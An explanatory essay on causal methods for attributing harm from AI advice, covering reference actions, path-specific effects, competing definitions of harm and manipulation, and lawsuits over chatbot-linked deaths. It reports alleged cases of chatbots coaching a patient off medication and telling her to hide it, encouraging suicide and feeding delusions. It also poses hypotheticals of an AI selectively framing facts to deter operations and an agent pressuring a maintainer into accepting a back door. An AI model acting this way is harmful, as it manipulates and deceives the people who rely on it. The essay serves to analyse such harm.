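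Unrolling the graph over several rounds multiplies the routes from the AI's first recommendation to the outcome. Assume that the first round affects the second only through the patient's condition, which then influences the second recommendation, the second decision and the outcome. The number of routes rises from two in one round to eight after two rounds and 32 after three. Only two of the eight avoid the clinician's decisions, and one of those passes through the AI's second recommendation. If the clinician remembers the first recommendation when she sees the second, there are more routes still.

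Farquhar and colleagues unroll their graph in this way for agents such as recommender systems, with one node at each step for the delicate part of the world, such as users' preferences, and another for the rest. To evaluate a single action, they assume that the agent will afterwards follow the policy it currently expects to follow. Its later actions then have equations like any other variable, and can depend on the first action's effects. The length of a step also matters, because if the clinician and the AI go back and forth several times in an hour, a graph with hourly steps hides that loop inside a single step.

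### Checking the finished graph

Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because an arrow allows for an effect of any size, including zero on average, while a missing arrow rules out any direct effect. For each pair of nodes without an arrow, the analyst should ask whether changing one could alter the other if everything else in the graph stayed fixed. For example, the graph with the treatment node has no arrow from the recommendation to survival. If recommending E delays treatment D, as in the earlier variation, the analyst has to either restore that arrow or add a node for the delay. The analyst should check just as carefully for missing common causes. A short-staffed shift might make the clinician more likely to accept bad advice and also make the patient less likely to survive, whatever treatment he receives.

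Some nodes combine things that should be separate. Total cholesterol is the standard example. Raising "good" cholesterol and raising "bad" cholesterol both raise the total but affect the heart differently, so "the effect of raising total cholesterol" is ambiguous. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* points out that this ambiguity would remain even without confounding or random error. "Override" has the same problem on a real ward if it covers both giving a slightly smaller dose of the recommended drug and giving a different drug. Making the clinician override more often could then help or harm patients, depending on which kind of override she adds.

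The opposite mistake is to draw one thing as two nodes. Each node should be something that could change while the others stay fixed. The recommendation and the treatment pass this test, since a simulation suite could set the screen and the pump separately. Designers of a recommender system might fail it if they draw users' preferences and clicks as two nodes but define a preference as whatever a user tends to click on. They could not then reward the system for clicks while holding preferences fixed, because any lasting change in what a user clicks on would count as a change in preferences.

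## Choosing the comparison: what the AI and the people would have done otherwise

After drawing the graph, the analyst still has to choose a reference action, because the effect of a recommendation depends on what it is compared with. In the ward example, the reference action has so far been recommending C, and compared with that, recommending E raises survival by 0.12. But the AI could also have given no recommendation. Suppose the clinician then decides for herself and always gives D, and survival is 0.80. Compared with giving no recommendation, recommending E lowers survival by 0.12.

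The split between the AI and the clinician changes too. If the reference is no recommendation, we hold the clinician to choosing D herself, so E never reaches a patient and its direct effect is zero instead of −0.08. The entire loss of 0.12 runs through the clinician, because she accepts E 30% of the time.

The reference could also be a recommendation of D. If she always accepts D, survival is again 0.80 and the total effect of E is again −0.12. But holding her response at "accept" now means every patient gets E, and only 40% survive. The direct effect is therefore −0.40, and her overrides raise survival by 0.28.

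| Reference action | Survival under it | Total effect of E | Direct effect | Effect through the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend C | 0.56 | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.20 |
| No recommendation | 0.80 | −0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Recommend D | 0.80 | −0.12 | −0.40 | +0.28 |

All three rows use the treatment-first split because, with no recommendation as the reference, the response-first split would require a survival rate for patients whose clinician accepts advice that the AI never gave. Changing only the reference changes whether the result is attributed to the AI or to the clinician. A vendor who wanted to blame the clinician would compare E with no recommendation, and the clinician's lawyer would compare E with D.

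### What speaks for each reference

Doing nothing is a natural point of comparison for an AI that only gives advice. A patient's family is likely to ask whether he would have been better off without the AI's advice, and this comparison answers that question.

Comparing an AI's action with doing nothing works badly when the system is already in control. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. It will hit that car within 8 seconds, less than the 10 seconds its designers allow for the driver, Bob, to take over, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. Doing nothing would have injured Bob much more severely, so by that comparison the car helped him. Bob objects that he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt if the car had alerted him. The manufacturer had limited the car to hitting the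 fence or doing nothing in such cases, and leaving out the alert is enough to make hitting the fence look like the best the car could do.

Usual practice is a fairer reference where people have come to rely on it. Beckers and colleagues give the example of an American waiter who gets no tip. He loses income he normally receives, whereas a waiter in a country where nobody expects tips does not. But if usual practice is bad, comparing against it can make other bad practices look acceptable. If every hospital in a region used an AI that recommended C, then C would be usual practice there and E would count as an improvement, even though patients would do better if either system were switched off.

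A trusted policy is one that somebody has vetted in advance, such as a clinical guideline. Its advantage is that nobody can choose it to suit the outcome of a particular case. It can also involve chance, as in a protocol that recommends D for half the patients at random and C for the other half. That protocol would lead to a survival rate of 0.68, and E makes no difference on average compared with it.

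The risk is that an institution will propose its own policy as the trusted one. In another case from Beckers and colleagues, an AI that reads brain scans misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The hospital and the family agree that a human would probably have saved him. The hospital argues that because the AI is more accurate than humans overall, the family should compare the outcome only with outcomes that could have occurred under the policy of using it. Under that comparison, no mistake the AI makes while working as intended can count against the decision to use it.

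The best available act is the strictest reference, and it suits an expert who could have been expected to find that act. It depends heavily on which acts the analyst counts as available, as Bob's dispute with the manufacturer shows, and the analyst can easily judge with hindsight.

With advice, the correct recommendation is also not necessarily the best act, because people may respond badly to it. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) explicitly assumes what people usually just hope, that a correct prediction leads to a better outcome for a patient than a wrong one would have. A trial of two models can prove this assumption false if, among patients for whom the models disagree and one is right, patients do better under the model that was wrong. E's advantage over C does not contradict the assumption, since both recommendations are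 wrong. The assumption would fail on a ward where clinicians dismissed correct warnings as false alarms but double-checked wrong ones.

### What the people would have done

Choosing a reference action also requires deciding how people would have responded to it. The survival rate of 0.80 without a recommendation holds only if the clinician can still find D unaided. Suppose that after years of relying on the AI, she gives D only half the time when it makes no recommendation, and C otherwise. Survival without a recommendation falls to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the effect of E rises from −0.12 to +0.03. The AI's advice looks better only because relying on the AI has made the clinician worse. To detect this, the hospital would have to compare the AI with clinicians who had never depended on it.

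People may also compensate for the reference action. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a drug trial in which untreated patients receive additional care, so comparing the two groups would understate the drug's effect. If the question is how good the drug itself is, Richens and colleagues suggest keeping no treatment as the reference but excluding the effect of the additional care.

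Another option is to use the person's own answer as the reference. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) studies people who propose a set of possible answers, such as diagnoses, and an AI that replies with its own set. It defines counterfactual harm as the AI's set leaving out the right answer when the person's set included it. The user sets a limit on how often this may happen, and an algorithm adjusts the AI's sets to stay within that limit.

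In a single exchange, the person answers before seeing anything from the AI, so the AI hasn't influenced the answer used for comparison. In a longer conversation, the AI's earlier replies influence what the person proposes next. Noorani and colleagues therefore let the user of their algorithm choose when a person counts as having had the right answer: if it is in her latest proposal, if it was in her last two, or if she has proposed it at any point. The choice matters because the algorithm controls the AI's sets but not what it writes. An AI could keep the right diagnosis in its set while arguing against it in the text. If the clinician then dropped that diagnosis, its loss would count as counterfactual harm under a rule based on all her proposals, but not under one based only on her latest.

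### Harm measured against a default action

The most common philosophical definition of harm is also a comparison. According to the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues turn this into a formula. Their default action, written $\bar a$, plays the part of the reference action. Let *w*(*y*) be the person's utility, or how well off she is, when the outcome is *y*. The harm done by action *a* to a patient in condition *s* whose outcome was *y* is then

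$$h(a,s,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,s,y)\,\max\{0,\;w(y^*)-w(y)\}.$$

The probability is the chance, given everything the record shows about this patient, that his outcome would have been *y*\* under the default action. The second factor is how much better off he would have been, with zero in place of any negative number, so that a chance of having been helped doesn't cancel a chance of having been harmed. (Richens and colleagues also let utility depend on the action and the patient's condition.)

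They illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. If the default action is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole built from trial data, they found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

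The same method gives the harm of recommending E. With C as the default action, recommending E harms the 30 patients in every 1,000 whom the switch from C kills and benefits the 150 whom it saves. With no recommendation as the default, and the same assumptions about patients and clinicians as before, recommending E harms 120 and benefits none. The 120 are the patients whose clinician accepts E and who would have survived on D but not on E.

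Richens and colleagues propose that an AI should maximize utility minus a penalty of λ times the harm. Suppose an AI has to recommend either C or E. With C as the default, E scores 0.68 − 0.03λ and C scores 0.56, so for any λ above 4 the AI recommends C, even though more patients would survive with E. With no recommendation as the default, E scores 0.68 − 0.12λ and C scores 0.56 − 0.24λ, so the AI recommends E however large λ is. When a designer trains an agent against a default, the choice of default therefore affects what the agent does as well as how much blame it gets.

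A default that keeps moving raises a further problem. In medicine it is often the current standard of care, which changes whenever doctors adopt something new. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent a tuberculosis example in which each change looks sensible and the end result is worse than the start:

- Without treatment, one patient in six dies and the others keep a dormant infection.
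- Strong antibiotics cure half of the patients, with side effects, and leave the rest with an extensively drug-resistant infection. At least half of patients do better on them than untreated.
- Weak antibiotics cure one patient in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection. At least half do better on them than on strong antibiotics.

Yet at least two thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud conclude that doctors should compare average utilities, which can't form a cycle like this.

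Their example works because their measure of harm counts how many patients do worse and ignores how much worse they do. The formula from Richens and colleagues avoids the circle because it includes the size of each loss. A patient's loss between the first treatment and the last can't be greater than the sum of his losses at each step. So if the gain in average utility is at least λ times the harm at every step, it is also at least λ times the harm over the whole change from first to last.

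### The thief and the golf clubs

Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs. If she hadn't, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that Alice did him no harm. Philosophers call this preemption, because Alice's act prevents another act that would have had the same result.

Richens and colleagues deal with it by calculating harm along chosen paths. Let Alice and Eve each be 1 if they rob Bob and 0 if they don't, and let Bob be 1 if he ends up with his clubs:

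$$\text{Eve}=1-\text{Alice},\qquad \text{Bob}=(1-\text{Alice})(1-\text{Eve}).$$

Alice's actual value is 1, so Eve is 0 and Bob is 0. The default action is that Alice doesn't rob Bob, so we set Alice to 0. If we let everything else respond, Eve becomes 1, Bob stays at 0 and the harm is zero. To get the direct harm, we block the path from Alice to Eve, which keeps Eve at her actual value of 0. Bob then becomes 1, so the direct harm Alice did him is 1.

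This calculation holds other people's actions fixed at what they actually did, whereas the direct effects in the table held the clinician's actions fixed at what she would have done under the reference action. On the ward, with C as the default, the direct harm of E is therefore 0.03, the same size as the direct effect in the response-first split. Like that split, the calculation ignores bad advice that the clinician overrides, which is a drawback.

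In the omission case, Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. He would have been better off with them, but few people would say that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues make "not giving" the default action, so Alice's choice matches the default and the harm is zero. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them does him a harm of 1.

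For an AI, this means that if silence is the default action, it can never be harmful. That seems right for a chatbot that doesn't volunteer medical advice while helping with a recipe, but wrong for a system that a hospital bought to warn of dangerous drug combinations and that didn't warn of one, because that system is in the clerk's position.

### Harm measured against a default utility

Beckers and colleagues reject the default action. In their definition, an act harms a person if two conditions hold. First, the person's outcome must be worse than a default utility, a level of wellbeing that the analyst sets to fit the context. Second, the act must be an actual cause of that outcome, meaning that some alternative act would have led to a better outcome if certain other variables had kept their actual values. They call the harm strict if that alternative, with nothing held fixed, would have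 left the person no worse off than the act did.

Alice harms Bob under this definition too. We hold Eve at 0, so Bob would have kept his clubs, and we take the utility of having them as his default. In the omission case, the default utility is that of a man without golf clubs, so there is no harm. The self-driving car harms its driver, but the harm is not strict if the car's only alternative was to do nothing. If the car could have alerted him and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict. Whether the harm is strict therefore depends on a guess about how the driver would have responded to a warning.

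Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can never be harmful under the definition Richens and colleagues use. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction to the drug, the doctor has clearly harmed him, but the harm is zero when following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that this shows only that an action is not harmful compared with itself, and that to ask whether the drug harmed the patient, we should compare it with no treatment. The reply is sound, but it requires the analyst to know which question is being asked before choosing the default, and the parties to a dispute often disagree about the question.

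The objection about paths is more serious. Beckers and colleagues object that letting an analyst choose the paths gives him too much freedom to get the answer he wants. Two cases from Richens and colleagues give this some support. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob and thereby stops Eve from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach them, shoots him to spare him. The equations are the same in both cases, but Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the theft and conclude that Alice harms Bob, then use the total harm for the shooting and conclude that she doesn't. They defend this by saying that "did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous and that the paths, like the default, are part of the question. But they choose the paths by their intuition about the verdict, and a company defending its AI could do the same.

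Beckers and colleagues remove this freedom by letting any choice of fixed variables count, provided it reveals a better outcome. Richens and colleagues show a drawback of this with the example of an officer who doesn't swim out to save a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't, so the soldier would have died either way. But if we hold the first sharpshooter at "doesn't shoot", as actually happened, a rescue attempt would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, and even as having strictly harmed him.

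If we measure harm against a default utility, a harmful act can also count as harmless when someone else makes up the loss. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who takes money from Bob, and a colleague who then takes pity on Bob and replaces it. Bob ends up with what he had at the start, so if that is his default utility, the theft does not count as harm. The analyst can avoid this result only by setting the default higher than anything Bob had reason to expect.

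Their last objection is to a numerical version of the rival definition, which measures harm against the best alternative in each case. By that measure, treatment 1 is harmful because some patients who die on it would have lived on treatment 2, even though it leaves nobody worse off than taking nothing would have.

For judging an AI, a default action is easier to specify in advance than a default utility. A hospital can write down "compare with no recommendation" before the system goes live, and anyone can check later whether the reviewers kept to it. The hospital would also have to choose the paths beforehand, because a written default does little good if the reviewers can still choose them after the patient has died.

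Neither definition depends on whether the AI anticipated the harm. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an AI's behaviour only narrows down how much harm it expects a decision to do relative to a baseline. They treat the AI as if it acted on an internal causal model, and the limit holds even if the AI correctly predicts the results of each decision. The expected harm depends on how the same patient would fare under both decisions. An AI can be right about the survival rate for each decision and still hold any of several views about which patients would survive both.

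## Choosing which paths count against the AI

To fix the paths in advance, a hospital has to decide which of its AI's effects through people to count. Neither excluding nor including every effect that runs through a human decision works. If the hospital excludes them all, an AI that tricks a patient into harming himself is counted as having done no harm, because the patient made the decision. If it includes them all, an AI that tells a patient the truth about a drug's side effects is held responsible for anything he does in response.

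The formulas for path-specific effects work equally well for any set of paths, so they can't determine which paths should count against the AI. Richens and colleagues observe that analysts usually exclude a path because they don't see what happens along it as a natural consequence of the action, but give no test for what counts as natural.

### Three messages with the same graph

Suppose an AI can send patients a message before they decide whether to have an operation. If it sends nothing, 100 out of 1,000 patients decline the operation. If it sends the message, another 200 also decline. Within a year, 5% of the patients who have the operation die, compared with 20% of those who decline it. If the 200 who change their minds face the same risks as everyone else, the message leads to 200 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 30 more deaths.

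Now imagine three versions of the message, each of which changes 200 minds:

- The full message gives the risks of having the operation and of declining it, and explains that recovery takes six months. Some patients decide they would rather take their chances than spend six months recovering.
- The selective message mentions only that two patients died in this operating theatre last month, which is true. The hospital trained the system to keep the number of operations down, and in training this fact turned out to put patients off.
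- The mistaken message states that the operation kills half of the people who have it. The figure comes from an error in the system's data that nobody had noticed.

All three messages affect survival only through the patient's decision. They share a graph and every probability in it, so an analyst gets 30 deaths for each message if the path is included and none if it is excluded. To tell the messages apart, the analyst needs facts that aren't in the graph, such as what the patients understood or why the system sent that message. Checking whether the message is true isn't enough, because true statements can manipulate people too. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*: someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about recent crashes.

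The table shows how many deaths would count against the AI under the two simple answers and under four rules meant to improve on them.

| Rule | Full message | Selective message | Mistaken message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude all human decisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Include all human decisions | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Exclude free and informed choices | 0 | disputed | 30 |
| Include foreseeable responses | 30 | 30 | disputed |
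| Include intended responses | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Include responses that bypass reasoning | 0 | disputed | 0 |

### Excluding free and informed choices

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person usually breaks the causal chain between the first person's act and the harm. In one of their examples, a man who throws a lit cigarette into bracken causes a forest fire if a breeze fans the flames. If the flames are dying and somebody else deliberately pours petrol on them, that other person causes the fire. The House of Lords applied this principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). The defendant had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, an informed adult, who injected himself and died. The judges held that the defendant was not guilty of manslaughter.

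Under this rule, the AI doesn't answer for the patients who declined after reading the full message. It answers for all 30 deaths after the mistaken message, because those patients were not informed. For mixed cases, let *m* stand for the message and 0 for no message, and let $F_m$ be 1 if the decision a patient makes on reading the message is free and informed, and 0 otherwise. Each patient's decision then enters the calculation as

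$$H^{*}=\begin{cases}H_0 & \text{if } F_m=1,\\ H_m & \text{if } F_m=0.\end{cases}$$

With *Y* = 1 now meaning that the patient dies, the effect that counts against the AI is

$$P(Y_{m,H^{*}}=1)-P(Y_0=1).$$

Suppose 40 of the 200 patients put off by the mistaken message check the figure with a surgeon and learn it is wrong. They decline anyway, because the conversation has made them think about the six months of recovery. The calculation leaves those 40 out, so 160 × 0.15 = 24 deaths count against the AI. An ordinary path-specific effect can't leave out only some patients, because it switches an arrow off for everyone or for no one.

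The selective message is harder to classify. It is surely better to count its readers as uninformed, because they never learned that declining the operation is four times as dangerous as having it, even though everything they read was true. But this requires a standard for how much a patient has to know.

The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, have sued OpenAI in a case that raises this problem. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for stopping her seizure medication over about 25 days and told her not to mention it at a doctor's appointment, and that she died as a result. OpenAI had not yet answered in court when the report was published, and the allegations are unproven. If they are true, she chose to follow the schedule, but whether her choice was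 informed depends on what she understood about the danger. The advice not to mention the schedule would also have denied her a warning from the people best able to explain that danger.

The rule works badly when people freely choose to do terrible things. If a man tells a chatbot that he means to shoot strangers and it helps him plan, his act is free and informed, so none of the deaths count against the chatbot. Hart and Honoré would reply that people can be responsible for harm they did not strictly cause. Someone who leaves a friend's house unlocked may be responsible for a burglary because he had a duty to guard against it. A court can consider such duties separately, but a hospital committee that sees only a harm score may take a zero to mean that the chatbot did nothing wrong.

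### Counting what somebody could foresee

Another rule counts a human response against the AI if somebody could reasonably have predicted it. This covers the man who announces his plans, because anyone could predict what he might do with the help. OpenAI has used the same idea to defend itself against a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI wants a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

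This rule works badly for the full message. After a few months the hospital can predict quite accurately how many patients will decline once they have read about the recovery, so all 30 deaths count against a message that nobody would want to suppress. An AI trained on this score would learn to leave the recovery out. Defenders of the rule can reply that in negligence law, foreseeability only limits how far a careless person's liability extends, and giving patients the facts is not careless. The deaths would then not count against the full message, but the analyst would have to decide whether the message was wrongful before calculating its harm, so the result couldn't be evidence that it was wrongful.

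It also matters whose foresight is the standard. A system that has seen thousands of patients may predict their reactions better than its designers can. If the standard is what the designers could foresee, the system is held least responsible where it is best able to exploit people. If the standard is what the system itself predicted, somebody has to find out what those predictions were. Neither standard settles how to treat the mistaken message, because anyone could predict that patients would refuse an operation if told it kills half of them, but nobody could have predicted that the system would tell them that.

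### Counting what the system aimed at

Under the intent rule, only the responses that the system aimed at count. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They add that this makes no claim about machine minds and doesn't excuse the designers. They also describe Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's causal definition, under which a system intends an action if it took the action, had alternatives, and could not have expected a better result from any of them, judging by its own world model and utility function. Farquhar and colleagues adopt a simpler version that doesn't require looking inside the system. They say that an agent influences something intentionally if it has an incentive to influence it and does so.

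The hospital could test whether the selective message was intentional. Kenton and others, cited by Carroll and colleagues, define an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. So the hospital could retrain its system in a simulation where mentioning the two deaths no longer puts patients off. If the retrained system stops mentioning them, this suggests that the original system mentioned them because doing so put patients off.

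The hospital's system aimed to reduce operations, though, not to cause deaths. The table counts the 30 deaths because it applies the rule to the patients' response. If the rule required the system to aim at the harm itself, the selective message would also score zero. Very few systems aim at harm, so under that version almost no harm that runs through human responses would count against the AI.

The intent rule, in either version, works poorly for language models, because a model can learn to flatter or pressure people by imitating novels and web pages, and then do so when this serves no objective. Carroll and colleagues give a reason for keeping intent in the definition of manipulation anyway. A system that tries random actions during training might once happen to produce a covert, harmful message that raises its score, and it seems wrong to call that manipulation unless the system regularly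 sends such messages. This supports considering intent when predicting what a system will do next, but it does little to justify leaving a patient's death out of the count.

The rule can also be too broad. Carroll and colleagues mention software that learns to order maths exercises so that students improve. The software is designed to change what students believe, and a student can ask for this influence. Some researchers would classify all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm, but their definition would cover the maths software as well as the selective message.

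### Counting what bypassed the person's reasoning

The last rule depends on how the influence worked. Carroll and colleagues emphasise covertness, which is how unaware a person is of the way an AI is trying to change him. They call the influence persuasion if he is aware of it and agrees, and coercion if he is aware of it but doesn't agree. Awareness is hard to measure by asking people whether an AI changed their behaviour, because the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

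Outright falsehoods are difficult for this rule to handle. Patients who decline the operation because they believe it kills half of those who have it are reasoning well, so the mistaken message doesn't bypass their deliberation and scores zero. Defenders of the rule can add false beliefs as a separate ground for counting a path. Kenton and others do something like this by listing faulty mental states alongside bypassed deliberation, and Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. This addition works, but it makes the rule very similar to the one about free and informed choices.

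The rule also covers some influence that few people object to. Graphic pictures of the damage from smoking appeal to a smoker's emotions and may tell him nothing new, but they don't seem clearly manipulative. Kenton and others concede that their definition might wrongly include a story that plays on the emotions.

*New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (IT-Online, 2026) describes a complaint over the suicide of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. No court has tested this claim, but if it is true, ChatGPT influenced him through his reasoning rather than by bypassing it. A defender of the rule could reply that a 15-year-old can't be expected to counter such arguments, and the complaint itself alleges that developing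 minds are not equipped to handle ChatGPT. But that reply depends on who heard the argument, whereas the rule was supposed to depend on how the influence worked.

### Persuasion measured in pence

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured influence that could work only through a person's own decision in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In one of their four experiments, 2,888 people had a text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, and a control group talked about something unrelated. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

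No money reached the charity unless a donor chose to give it, so an analyst who excludes effects that run through human decisions must put the AI's effect at zero. Under the intent rule, the whole 21.3 pence counts because the researchers had instructed the AI to raise donations. Under the free-and-informed rule, the figure depends on how well the donors understood what they heard. The amount counts in the AI's favor here because the money went to a good cause, but the same calculation would apply to a chatbot that raised money for a fraud.

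The other three experiments, on political opinions, give some idea of how well people understand what a persuasive AI tells them. The AI wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The more checkable claims a conversation contained, the further people's opinions tended to move, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People could barely tell when a persuader was being inaccurate, as the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up". When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

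It is unclear whether this many claims bypass a person's reasoning. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast messages may leave people less chance to evaluate the claims and argue back. If so, they would expect the AI's effect to fade faster than a human's, because people tend to hold on less to opinions they have not thought through. But the AI's effect did not fade faster. Five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. This is indirect evidence that the AI did not simply overwhelm people.

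The findings are more troubling for the free-and-informed rule. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, so someone can feel well informed when they aren't. An analyst who needs a value for $F_m$ therefore has to check what the AI told people rather than ask them whether they understood it.

### When the human response prevents the harm

People can also stop the harm. Suppose an AI agent asks the volunteer who maintains a piece of open-source software to accept a change with a hidden back door, and keeps pressing him. He accepts 90% of honest changes but only 5% of changes like this one. If the reference action is submitting an honest change, the AI's total effect is to raise the probability of a back door by 0.05. If we exclude his response by holding his acceptance rate at the 90% he gives honest changes, the effect is 0.90. The effect that runs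 through his vigilance is therefore −0.85.

Excluding human responses makes this agent look worse, but it made the deceptive messages look harmless. A company that sold both systems would want to exclude human responses when defending the messages and include them when defending the agent. As on the ward, it could also reduce the agent's direct effect to zero by defining the default action as making no request.

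If the company must commit to one rule, the maintainer's case shows how the candidates differ. His refusals are free and informed, so the free-and-informed rule excludes them and holds the agent responsible for 0.90 (assuming that he never accepts a back door in a change he would have refused if it were honest). The intent rule also gives 0.90, because the agent was not aiming at a refusal. The foreseeability rule gives 0.05 if somebody could have predicted that he would refuse, so an agent that pressed back doors only on vigilant people would seem almost harmless. Criminal law avoids this result by punishing attempts even when they fail.

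The free-and-informed rule seems the best of the four for reviewing past cases. It gives sensible results for the full message, the mistaken message and the maintainer, and it also works for the selective message if "informed" means knowing the facts that matter to the choice. Its drawback is that somebody has to judge each person's decision separately.

### Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers have not settled on any one of these rules. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, combines several of them. It bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision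 causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to somebody.

The distortion therefore does not have to be intended, because the effect is enough. The full message falls outside the ban because it improves patients' ability to decide. The selective message may well fall under it. The mistaken message is more debatable, since an unnoticed error in the data is hard to call a technique. A separate ban in European law covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. This ban can cover harm that comes through argument with a child, if the system exploited the child's age.

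U.S. courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act that ends the liability of anyone who was careless earlier. A California appeals court described two exceptions in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A careless defendant can be liable if he caused a mental condition that led to an uncontrollable impulse to suicide. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress can be liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the death. In effect, the court made liability depend on whether the suicide was a free act when the defendant was careless, and on the defendant's intent when he was malicious.

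In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died at 16, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on how to kill himself (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a filing quoted in Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the chatbot. It also claims that he had had suicidal thoughts since the age of 11 and that people had ignored his cries for help. The company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

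These defences address different causal questions. "Misuse" treats Adam's own act as the intervening act, and "unforeseeable" relies on the foreseeability rule. His earlier suicidal thoughts bear on the comparison, because they suggest that he might have died even without ChatGPT. The 100 directions to seek help bear on what counts as the AI's act, since a court could consider the whole conversation or only the replies that the family says encouraged him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replies that Adam used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". A court would still have to test both sides' claims.

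Raine's case is one of twelve that the San Francisco court has agreed to coordinate, a step that does not decide their merits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes the motion for coordination, which described eight of them. Four of the eight, not including Raine's, allege a violation of California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. That law would make little sense if the dead person's own decision always broke the causal chain. It may therefore help those plaintiffs establish causation despite that decision, if they can prove that the encouragement was deliberate.

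*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot, did not produce a ruling on causation. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the court let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed in May 2025, and that the case settled before the court reached their merits. Mondaq says the court left open whether the chatbot was a product, but The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court decided that it was, because the allegations concerned specific design features. This question affects the choice of paths because, if the wrongful act is the design, a court doesn't have to sort the chatbot's individual messages into honest and manipulative ones. It still has to decide whether the boy's own act broke the chain of causation.

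A federal judge has recognized that one chatbot's effects on two people can raise separate questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and lawsuits on behalf of both estates allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI argued that the federal suit should not go ahead alongside the one in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed in April 2026, partly because whether the chatbot caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's. He did not rule on either question. Both alleged paths run through Soelberg's decisions, but the path to Adams's death includes no decision of her own, so nobody can argue that she misused the chatbot.

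### Labelled paths in fairness research

Researchers on algorithmic fairness have also had to choose which paths count as unfair. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, largely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. Part of the effect of sex on admission therefore ran through the applicant's choice of department, which seems acceptable.

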